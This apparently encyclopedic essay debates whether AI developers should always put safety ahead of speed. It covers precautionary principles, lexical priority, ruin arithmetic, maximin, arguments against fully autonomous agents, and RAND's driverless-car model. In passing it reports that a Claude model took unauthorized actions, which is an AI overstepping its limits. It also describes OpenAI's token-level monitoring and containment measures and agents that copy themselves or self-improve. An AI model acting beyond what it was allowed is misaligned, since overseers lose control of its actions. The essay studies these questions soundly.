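# Safety against speed in building autonomous AI: a fixed priority or a judgement in each case?

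## The question and its terms

People who build autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to choose between making a system safer and finishing it sooner, and they disagree about how to choose. Some hold that safety must take priority whenever the two conflict. Others would judge each project on its own expected benefits and risks. A third group thinks that speed should usually take priority, because people go without a useful system's benefits until it is finished. They disagree partly about facts, namely what people lose when a system is delayed, whether anyone can measure a new system's risks well enough to weigh them, and whether a company that promises to put safety first will keep the promise while its competitors keep working at full speed. Some of the disagreement also arises because people use "safety first" for several different policies.

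### What an autonomous AI system is

Researchers have no agreed definition of an "AI agent". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the confusion to the 1970s, when computer scientists first took up the term, and find that it persists among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The common element appears in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which describes a person supplying a goal and the system splitting it into subtasks and carrying out each one without direct human intervention. An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, is therefore an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. This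 definition includes a program that reads the inbox, answers the messages and books the meetings, but not a chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send.

Developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from capability, because a very capable agent may stop at regular intervals to ask its user for feedback, and a weak one may run alone on a simple task. A developer can therefore reduce risk without improving the model by making the agent ask more often. The amount of safety work also depends on how the agent is designed. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent that follows a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need more rigorous verification and monitoring.

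### Why safety work takes time

Innovation speed, in this debate, means how soon a developer builds, trains or releases a new capability. Safety work can slow each of these stages. Testers need time with a model before anyone else uses it. Containment, which means limiting what a system can reach, also limits what researchers can do with it. Monitoring uses computing power and staff, and the developer has to go back and repair any fault it reveals.

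OpenAI published unusually concrete figures on the trade-off between safety and speed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after a security incident that involved its own models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It began to require stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and it put more controls between its riskier jobs and the internet. Engineers then had to review the halted jobs one by one before any could restart, and a significant number were still waiting on August 18. The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring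 takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These are the company's own estimates, published when it had reason to show that it was taking the incident seriously, but it is clear how such measures slow research.

Staff are limited too. In 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies also paused some training that summer, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

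Documentation can delay the release of an AI system, as engineering can. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) that commits to writing one has to gather the evidence first and hold the release if the evidence falls short. During the delay, people go without any benefits the system would have brought and suffer any harms it would have prevented.

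### When there is no conflict

Much safety work adds no time to a project, or saves as much time as it takes. "Responsible AI" (RAI) is the corporate name for practices that limit the harm an organisation's AI does. In 2022 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 22 AI experts, including academics and people who research, build, manage or sell AI systems for a living, whether they agreed that responsible AI constrains AI-related innovation. *RAI Enables the Kind of Innovation That Matters* (Kiron, Renieris and Mills, 2022) reports that 19 of them disagreed or strongly disagreed.

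Some of the panel's reasons are about speed in the ordinary sense. Philip Dawson of the Schwartz Reisman Institute argued that responsible AI helps companies reach the market sooner. Linda Leopold, who ran responsible AI at the clothing company H&M, said that responsible AI systems are more reliable and earn more trust. Kiron and colleagues add that product teams experiment more freely when guardrails are in place. In their survey of more than 1,000 executives, nearly 40% of managers at companies with revenues of at least $100 million said that their responsible AI efforts were already speeding up innovation. At companies with mature programmes, 64% said so. The managers were judging their own programmes, though, and a well-run company may have both a mature programme and quick product development without one causing the other.

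Other panelists reached the same answer by redefining what is being slowed. Tshilidzi Marwala, then vice chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, said that attention to ethics and regulation addresses "harmful innovation" without hampering innovation as a whole. Kiron and colleagues accept that this might mean slowing or forgoing some applications, which they consider desirable. David Hardoon, chief data and AI officer at UnionBank of the Philippines, compared responsible AI to traffic rules, which do limit how fast a car may go. Anyone who measures speed as the time to a working product will read his answer as a conflict that safety ought to win. The panel is decent evidence that safety practices often help ordinary business software, but weak evidence about agents that write and run their own code. Businesses also still worry about speed. *AI Leaders Dive Into the Business Implications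 of AI at MIT* (LaMontagne, 2026) describes a 2026 MIT conference that centred on the tension between moving fast and getting AI right.

Safety and speed conflict when a safety step delays the developer's next milestone and nobody would have taken the step for any other reason. Even then, the conflict may depend on the period considered. OpenAI's delays followed an incident, and tighter containment a few months earlier might have taken less time than the emergency work did.

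### Three questions inside "safety first"

A fixed safety priority is a rule, adopted in advance, that safety takes precedence over speed whenever the two conflict. Two people can endorse such a rule and still disagree about most projects, because the definition doesn't specify which harms count, how strong the priority is, or whether it applies to single decisions or to the choice of a general rule.

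Definitions of AI safety differ in which harms they count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should cover any harm from developing or deploying AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic damage. They also document that safety researchers and organisations tend to reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while noting that the company's safeguards also address many lesser harms. An agent that wrongly rejects ten thousand job applicants does harm on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account but falls far below OpenAI's threshold. A developer who counts every harm will find an absolute priority for safety very hard to keep, because conflicts will arise almost daily, while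 one who counts only mass casualties can promise that priority and seldom have to act on it.

The priority can vary just as widely in strength. The strictest form is lexical priority, under which even the largest gain in speed cannot outweigh the smallest loss of safety. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) uses the standard philosophical example, in which no number of mild headaches could justify taking one innocent life. Lexical priority is the decision rule that matches what psychologists call a protected value, something people say they would not trade for any amount of something else. A risk threshold is less strict. It forbids projects above a certain level of risk, whatever their benefits, and lets benefits count below that level. A heavy weight is weaker still.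 It counts a unit of expected harm as equal to, say, ten units of benefit, so a large enough benefit can always prevail. Anthropic's security drive in 2026 looks like a heavy weight, since Gizmodo quoted the company as saying that the work took precedence over other work, including research, "where necessary". The precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for protective action before a harm is scientifically certain, concerns how much proof is needed before acting, and its versions differ on how much benefit they would give up.

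The priority can also apply either to individual decisions or to the policies that govern them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, illustrates the difference with criminal courts. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, a judge may still convict a defendant on strong evidence, because the judge does not know that the defendant is innocent. But a legislature that sets up a court system knows almost for certain that it will punish some innocent people, so the same principle seems to permit the conviction and forbid the courts. AI developers are in both positions because they approve individual projects and write the policies for approving hundreds. Considering policies as a whole can also favour a strict priority. Someone might weigh the advantages and disadvantages once and adopt a blunt rule, knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong answer,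 because they conclude that hurried reviewers with a stake in the outcome would make worse decisions.

### A procedure and a weight

Case-by-case evaluation means deciding on each project by weighing its expected benefits and risks. People often present it as the opposite of safety first, and surveys have offered the two as rival answers. In *Will Agents Replace Us?*, Balic (2025) asked 130 people how society should approach the ethical trade-offs of autonomous agents, and 30% chose case-by-case evaluation with expert oversight while 28% chose safety even at the cost of innovation. These are stated preferences, or what people say they would choose, which may differ from what they do.

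The two answers address different questions, however. "Case by case" describes a procedure, while "safety first" describes how much weight safety gets. A reviewer can examine every agent individually and still reject nearly all of them by giving expected harm a thousand times the weight of expected benefit. Fixed rules can also favour speed. A company that releases on the planned date unless testers find one of five listed faults is following a rule adopted in advance, without weighing harms against benefits. The two camps still disagree about whether a reviewer may ever approve a project that carries a real risk because its benefits are large. Lexical priority never allows this, while case-by-case evaluation sometimes does, and how often depends on the weight given to harm.

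### Three invented projects

An example with invented numbers shows how far the verdicts can differ. Suppose a developer is considering three projects, benefits and losses can be measured on one scale, and everyone knows the chance of harm. The last two assumptions are generous. The expected value of a project is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here, that is the benefit minus the chance of harm times the loss.

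| Project | Benefit | Chance of harm | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected loss | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| B | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 495 |
| C | 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A reviewer who uses expected value approves all three and ranks C highest. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of harm blocks C but allows A and B. If not building carries no risk, lexical priority blocks all three, including A, whose expected loss is a thousandth of its benefit.

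A heavy enough weight on expected losses can produce any of these verdicts. If expected losses count ten times over, C's expected loss of 1,000 becomes 10,000, which exceeds its benefit, and only C fails. B fails once the weight passes 100, and A once it passes 1,000. A weight of ten and the limit of 1 in 1,000 give the same verdicts here, but if C's benefit rises to 20,000, a reviewer using the weight approves it, while the limit still blocks it.

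The limit has its own difficulty, because two acts can each fall under a threshold but exceed it together, as Huemer describes. If a developer runs three independent projects like B, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 1.5 in 1,000. Whether the developer has broken its limit depends on whether the limit applies to each project or to the whole programme.

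What lexical priority requires depends on whether not building is free of risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, though he added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (reproduced in Willison 2026). Suppose C is such a defence, and going without it carries a 1 in 50 chance of the same loss. Building C is then the safer option, so lexical priority requires it.

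The rule also needs careful wording when every option carries some risk. The simplest way to put lexical priority into numbers is to give the harm an infinite loss, but Smith shows that this fails when a doctor has three medicines for an otherwise fatal disease, with chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. Any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so all three medicines score the same and the rule absurdly lets the doctor pick any of them. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, defends lexical priority against this kind of objection. Smith credits him with two repairs, which are to score the protected good and the lesser goods on separate scales, and to let people ignore a risk that is small enough. A developer who ignored any risk under 1 in 1,000 would approve A and B and block C, as the limit does.

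So far the developer has only been able to build or not build, but usually it can also build later. Suppose that six months of testing would cut C's chance of harm from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, and that the delay would reduce its benefit from 5,000 to 4,500. The expected loss drops to 50 and the net value rises from 4,000 to 4,450. The reviewer who goes by expected value now favours the delay too, and the project passes the limit. That reviewer would accept the testing as long as the delay reduced the benefit by no more than 950. If the reduction were larger, the reviewer would favour building C at once, while the limit would still require the six months of testing.

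## The case for always putting safety first

A developer who would delay project C for six months of testing, however much benefit the delay would lose, is refusing a trade that looks worthwhile. People who defend that refusal draw on engineering ethics, probability theory, decision theory and moral philosophy. Their arguments do not all support the same rule, and some support a weaker rule than always putting safety first.

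### Professional duty

Engineers whose designs can injure the public have a stronger duty to protect the public than to serve their employer. Autonomous AI can also injure the public, so the people who build it have the same duty. An early release usually serves the employer's interest, so safety comes before speed.

Professional codes support the first premise. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees". The code also covers conflicts between these duties. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering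 standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. ASABE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, for agricultural and biological engineers, has the same "paramount" clause.

Engineering codes give little support for reading "paramount" as lexical priority, though the word suggests it. In a review of these codes, NSPE describes public safety as the most fundamental obligation in most of them, yet puts the passage under the heading "Primum Inter Pares", Latin for first among equals. The clause containing "paramount" also covers the public's health and welfare. An AI agent that helps find a new drug a year sooner serves public health, so when the public gains from speed, the clause covers both sides of the trade-off. Engineers may also approve a bridge design that meets the applicable standards, even though the bridge could still collapse.

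The clause ranks the public above the client, so an engineer has to put safety first when the only reason to hurry is a competitor's launch or a quarterly target. NSPE adds that its code addresses individual engineers because people set company policies, so an engineer can't pass the duty on to the firm. The argument doesn't settle the harder dispute, in which people outside the company would also benefit from an earlier release.

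### Small chances of ruin add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use "ruin", a term from probability theory and insurance, for losses that can't be recovered from, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. They argue that if people repeatedly take a small risk of ruin, the chance that it eventually happens approaches certainty. Anyone who accepts one such risk as reasonable has no ground for refusing the next, identical one. Ruin also rules out any later gain that could make up for it. They conclude that nobody should accept any genuine risk of total ruin, however good the single bet looks.

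Suppose each decision to release a new system carries a 1% chance of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving fifty decisions is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, and after 69 decisions ruin is more likely than survival. If the risk is instead one in ten thousand, a figure Taleb and colleagues use as an example of a small risk, a society has a 99.5% chance of surviving fifty decisions but only a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand.

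If each successful release makes society 5% richer and each release has a 1% chance of losing everything, wealth still grows by almost 4% per decision on average. A reviewer who goes by expected value therefore approves all fifty releases and expects society to end up nearly seven times as rich. That average hides the risk of ruin, because society will get only one of two outcomes. It has a 60.5% chance of ending up more than eleven times as rich and a 39.5% chance of ending up with nothing.

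The arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same for every decision and that the risks are independent, and a critic can attack both assumptions. If developers learn enough to halve the risk each time, starting from 1%, the chance of survival never falls below 98%, no matter how many decisions follow. If there is a 1% chance that a whole line of technology is fatal and a 99% chance that it is harmless, the risks are not independent, and fifty releases carry the same total risk as one. The argument is therefore strongest against developers whose systems grow more dangerous as fast as their safety methods improve.

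Taleb and colleagues also make the bolder claim that permanent harm is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite gain and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. This faces the difficulty that Smith raised with the three medicines, because if every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, they all score the same. But the case against repeated risks doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. A 39.5% chance of ruin is appalling even if the loss is merely very large, and Nick Bostrom's argument from the number of people who could live in the future is one reason to think it is that large.

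They apply the rule only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. In their view, small-scale nuclear power falls outside it because its accidents are local and well studied, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate. Genetically modified crops fall inside it because they can spread and cross with wild plants. By the same test, an agent that scrambles one firm's accounts does limited harm. But a model running in thousands of connected companies might make the same mistake in all of them, and an agent that writes and runs new code might affect systems its developer has never seen.

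Taleb and colleagues show that greater uncertainty about a model widens the range of possible outcomes and so raises the chance of ruin. Someone who finds forecasts of AI disaster unreliable therefore has a reason for more caution, unless they have good evidence that the disaster is impossible.

### Choosing by the worst case

The ruin argument uses probabilities, which may not exist for new kinds of AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines three terms that decision theorists use to describe how much people know. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", they know the outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities. Under "ignorance", they don't know all the outcomes.

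The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and it doesn't require probabilities. As a general rule it is too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers must be unable to know the probabilities, or know them only very insecurely. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes considered must be realistic.

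The argument for safety is then that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case wherever these conditions hold, and that autonomous AI meets them, so developers should choose the safest course. The argument depends on whether autonomous AI does meet the conditions.

It seems to meet the condition on probabilities, at least for the most advanced systems. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. One member left because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks they disagreed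 because they were picturing different futures. In one, AI was a much stronger version of today's. In another, it controlled factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. In the third, people could not understand its reasoning at all.

A group that can't agree on the possible outcomes can hardly assign probabilities to them. It may even know too little for Gardiner's argument to apply, since maximin requires outcomes that people can at least rank. A defender can reply that people only need to agree on the worst outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control. But the condition that probabilities are unknown fails for an agent that books meetings, because its developer can count its mistakes and estimate how often they will happen.

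The condition on gains is harder to meet. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people give up a modest sum to avoid losing their home. People who want advanced AI soon hope for much more than a modest sum, and a patient with an incurable disease cares a lot about gains above the present minimum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stricter reading by Aldred, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. That reading makes the condition easier to defend, but it assumes the lexical priority that the argument was meant to establish.

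The third condition concerns unacceptable outcomes, but it also requires an acceptable guaranteed minimum. Humanity acting together might secure that minimum by not building the most dangerous systems, but one company can't, because a competitor may build them anyway. If so, the worst case of abstaining is as bad as the worst case of building, so maximin gives the company no reason to abstain.

Finally, some threats are more clearly realistic than others. Conitzer considers the cybersecurity risk from current AI undeniable after several hacking events, but finds less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. The system trained one after a single prompt and improved it when asked, though the new model was still weak. This is enough to call the threat credible, but it doesn't show that an AI system can build a successor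 better than itself.

Gardiner's conditions therefore fit a joint decision about self-improving AI much better than they fit one company's decision about an office assistant.

Other philosophers doubt that maximin is the right form of caution even where the conditions hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary, or fail, and in any case would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the worst result is 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, the right choice is the one with the smallest possible gap between its result and the result of the best choice. That gap could be 7 for doing nothing and at most 5 for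 adding the chemical, so the minimax regret choice is to add it. Hansson regards doing nothing as the cautious choice, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

*There is no core to precaution (2009)* goes further, denying that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about caution and proposing a handful of practices from navigation instead. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments (2023)* offers a way to give worst cases more, but not exclusive, attention. A developer who adopted that view would weigh harm heavily but would no longer follow a lexical rule.

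### Risks that other people did not accept

People may take large risks with their own lives, but they need a much stronger justification for imposing them on others. An autonomous system that fails badly can harm people who never used it, and its developer can't ask all of them for permission. Developers should therefore not impose a serious risk on the public to finish sooner.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a complaint of this kind when he resigned from Anthropic. Conitzer quotes him as saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Taleb and colleagues similarly distinguish a person who risks their own ruin, which is generally a private choice, from a policymaker who exposes a whole society to ruin. The argument also applies to smaller harms. An agent with access to its user's phone conversations could publish intimate details about the people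 on the other end, who never agreed to let it listen.

Taken strictly, the consent argument would forbid driving, since drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. The usual answer is that pedestrians also benefit from roads and have a say, through their governments, in the rules of the road. That answer turns the argument into one about who should decide, which a developer could satisfy by submitting to a public decision. The Wingspread statement, drawn up in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, requires a process that is "open, informed and democratic" and includes potentially affected parties. If a legislature approved a risky system after such a process, much of the objection from consent would disappear even though the risk remained. People not yet born would still have had no say, so the objection has more force against irreversible harm.

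Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Defenders of putting safety first can reply that harming someone is worse than failing to help. Many people believe this, but it is an additional moral premise, and someone who rejects it will see unconsenting victims whether development is fast or slow.

### Giving the bad forecast more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had extended the effects of human action so far that ethics had to take the distant future into account. He proposed a "heuristic of fear", under which people give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. The best argument for it is that forecasts about a powerful new technology are unreliable in both directions, and the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. People who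 heed a false alarm lose some benefits or receive them late, while people who ignore a true one may lose something they can never get back. They should therefore act as though the bad forecast were more likely.

Harris and Holm, as reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that the rule systematically discounts evidence on one side. They argue that following it would distort people's beliefs, which could slow science and do more harm than good in the long run. Other philosophers reply that scientists and regulators have different jobs. Scientists should estimate the risk as accurately as they can, while regulators, who aim to prevent harm, may require less evidence to treat something as dangerous than to treat it as safe.

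Without that separation, people may add the same caution twice. Take project B again, with a benefit of 500 and an expected loss of 5. A cautious reviewer who multiplies expected losses by twenty counts the loss as 100 and approves the project. If the safety team has already multiplied its estimate by ten, the reviewer sees an expected loss of 50, counts it as 1,000 and rejects a project that meets the reviewer's own standard. Accurate forecasts avoid this, but then all the caution lies in how the reviewer treats harm. The resulting rule might be strict or mild, and the fact that some errors do more harm than others doesn't show that it should be lexical.

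### Agents that write and run their own code

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face applied reasoning of this kind to AI agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels of control that a model can have over a program. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it chooses which tools to call and with what inputs; at the fourth, it decides on the next step and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them under fourteen values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how the benefits and risks changed from level to level.

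The researchers' main finding is that risks to people grow as users give up control. Security risks show why they draw a line at the top level. At the lower four, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the top level, an agent that writes its own code can create breaches that its developers didn't foresee. One failure may also lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent and extracts confidential information can use that information to damage the user's finances and find new victims. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and it took people comparing separate warning systems to discover the error.

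Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms. In their view, agents that leave people some control have a more favourable balance of risk and benefit. Their ban on full autonomy is fixed, but it rests on weighing harms against benefits rather than on lexical priority, so someone who found a large enough benefit could challenge it. They list the benefits that supporters claim: a better understanding of human intelligence, a counterweight to human error and irrationality, help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and large economic gains. They answer that even an AI with general human-level abilities should remain under some human control.

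The analysis doesn't estimate how often any of the harms occur. It also finds that assistance to users increases at every level, so "no clear benefit" can only mean no benefit that justifies the added risk. The boundary of the ban is unclear too. The text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while the summary of the levels mentions only creating and running new code. A programming agent that works inside a sealed test environment fits the summary's description but not the text's definition. Such agents are now in everyday use, so a developer would need to know which one applies.

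Human control is also less reliable than the missile example suggests. Conitzer asks whether a judge who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled a defendant high-risk will ever go against the label, and he expects that people would find it even harder to resist a system more capable than themselves. If he is right, many agents the ban permits are less safe than they look. That would strengthen the worry behind the ban but weaken the case for banning only the top level.

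### Weak and strong precaution

Critics of "always" usually aim at the precautionary principle, so it matters which version they mean. The weak version, which governments agreed to in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The strong version holds that people should act against a possible harm before anyone has established it, and that those who want to go ahead must prove safety. The Wingspread statement places this burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

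Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) uses a finer classification by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The last column below shows what each version might mean for an AI agent.

| Version | What it requires | Possible rule for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | Regulators may restrict agents before anyone proves that they cause such harm |
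| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which people have found or predicted harm | If faults appear after ten hours of unsupervised work, allow only two |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | Require the strongest known containment and monitoring |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | Forbid release until the developer shows this |

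Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism, since people buy smoke detectors without waiting for proof of a fire. He objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulation of any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that this version gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk and is therefore forbidden.

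His examples come mostly from health and the environment. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. A ban on nuclear power may push a country towards coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may make public supplies so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain more arsenic. The same problem arises in AI. If a developer releases an agent that is good at finding security flaws, attackers may use it. If the developer withholds it, hospitals and power companies may be left with flaws that it would have found. A rule against every plausible risk of serious harm forbids both releasing the agent and withholding it.

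Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to overlook the side effects of regulation. Similarly, a developer may picture the victims of a bad release in detail but hardly think of the people a delay would harm.

He also discusses an older, simpler objection, that a society that took costly steps against every risk, however improbable, would soon impoverish itself. When the European Commission wrote that health protection should take precedence over economic considerations, he replied that a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense and that large expenses can themselves damage health. The same reply applies to lexical priority, which blocked even project A and would block almost anything else people do, since hardly any useful activity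 is free of risk.

### Replies, and what remains of "always"

Defenders of the strong precautionary principle say that Sunstein attacks an exaggerated version of it. The legal scholar Noah Sachs argues that the principle allows for trade-offs and does not demand the elimination of all risk. It requires firms to research the risks of their products and justify them before harm occurs. This is a sensible rule for AI developers, who know their systems best. But if a firm can justify a risk by its benefits, someone has to weigh the two, and safety will not always come first.

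Limiting the rule to catastrophic or irreversible harm preserves more of the original idea. Taleb and colleagues use this limit to answer the objection that precaution would keep everyone at home for fear of crossing the road. A pedestrian looks before crossing, and one person's fatal mistake doesn't spread to the rest of humanity. They argue that technology improves through small, local failures, and their rule forbids only risks to the whole system. Under this version, a late or faulty office agent doesn't threaten ruin, so the developer can weigh delay against faults in the ordinary way. Most of Sunstein's examples also fall outside the rule, because neither a strict arsenic limit nor a lax one threatens a society's survival.

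The limit does not remove every paralysing choice. Jakub Pachocki argues that the world needs advanced AI as a defence against other AI. On this argument, either building it or holding back could lead to catastrophe. As with project C, a lexical rule then picks the less dangerous option, but applying it requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe from each. Taleb and colleagues would probably be suspicious of Pachocki's argument. They hold that removing the source of a threat is usually safer than adding an intervention against it, because interventions have effects that nobody foresees. That is good advice for someone who can remove the source, but a single AI company can stop only its own work.

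People who accept a ban on risks of ruin can also disagree about which activities belong in the catastrophic class. Sunstein cites golden rice, which is genetically modified to contain a source of vitamin A, as a benefit that precaution might block. Taleb and colleagues say that genetic modification threatens the whole food system and that other means, such as fortification, can supply the vitamin.

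Even with the limit, lexical priority needs one of the repairs that Smith credits to Lee-Stronach, which lets people ignore a risk that is small enough. Suppose a developer compares two agents, one of which is far more useful but increases the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a trillion. A strict rule would reject the more useful agent, because benefits count only when the chances of catastrophe are exactly equal, and in practice they almost never are. The rule is usable only if the developer may treat very small differences as zero.

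This repair weakens the argument from ruin, which was that small risks should not be dismissed one at a time, because taking a one-in-a-million risk a million times leaves only about a 37% chance of survival. Taleb and colleagues allow some risks to count as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Autonomous AI has no such record, so a developer would have to decide how much total risk is negligible over a whole programme of work. This leads to the numerical limits that some companies and regulators set.

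After these repairs, a strict rule remains, but it covers much less than "always put safety first" suggests. No benefit can justify a project that adds more than a negligible chance of irreversible catastrophe compared with the available alternatives, and the developer has to show that the project falls below that threshold. Of the three invented projects, the rule might block C and would certainly allow A if its loss were repairable. Expected values alone can't show which projects the rule blocks, because they don't distinguish permanent losses from repairable ones. For nearly all everyday agents, the developer would still weigh benefits against drawbacks.

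Within the narrow class of projects it covers, the rule still differs from case-by-case weighing because a larger benefit can't justify an exception. A developer might also adopt the rule to guard against its own later temptation to cut corners, but that is a separate argument, which depends on how companies behave under competition. Someone still has to judge whether a particular project belongs in the class. A programming agent might fall outside it while working in a sealed test environment, but inside it once someone gives the agent internet access and the ability to copy itself.

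## The case for weighing each case

A strict rule against irreversible catastrophe leaves nearly all ordinary agents to case-by-case evaluation. Supporters think this approach is more than a stopgap for projects too small to need a rule, because a fixed safety priority can itself cause deaths. Their best-known example comes from driverless cars.

### What waiting for perfect cars would cost

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the American research institute RAND summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a study by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They asked how safe driverless cars should be before the public can buy them. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90% of crashes. Delaying the sale of cars that crash less often than human drivers therefore leaves some deaths unprevented.

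Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the simple model behind the study in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, how soon driverless cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model estimates the deaths each year with and without driverless cars, but it doesn't predict whether the assumptions will come true. The researchers ran the model with 500 combinations of assumptions, two of which show the main result.

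| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% safer by 2035 | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though buyers adopt the better cars faster. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 combinations, and over the near term in most of them.

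The 10% advantage at the start contributes very little to this result. If such cars did 5% of the driving in a year with 37,000 deaths, they would prevent about 185 of them. Nearly all the gain comes from assuming that the cars improve rapidly and are already common when they do. Driving software improves with experience of different roads and weather, so the researchers expected widespread use to speed up improvement. If small test fleets could improve the software just as fast, waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths, but the researchers thought this implausible.

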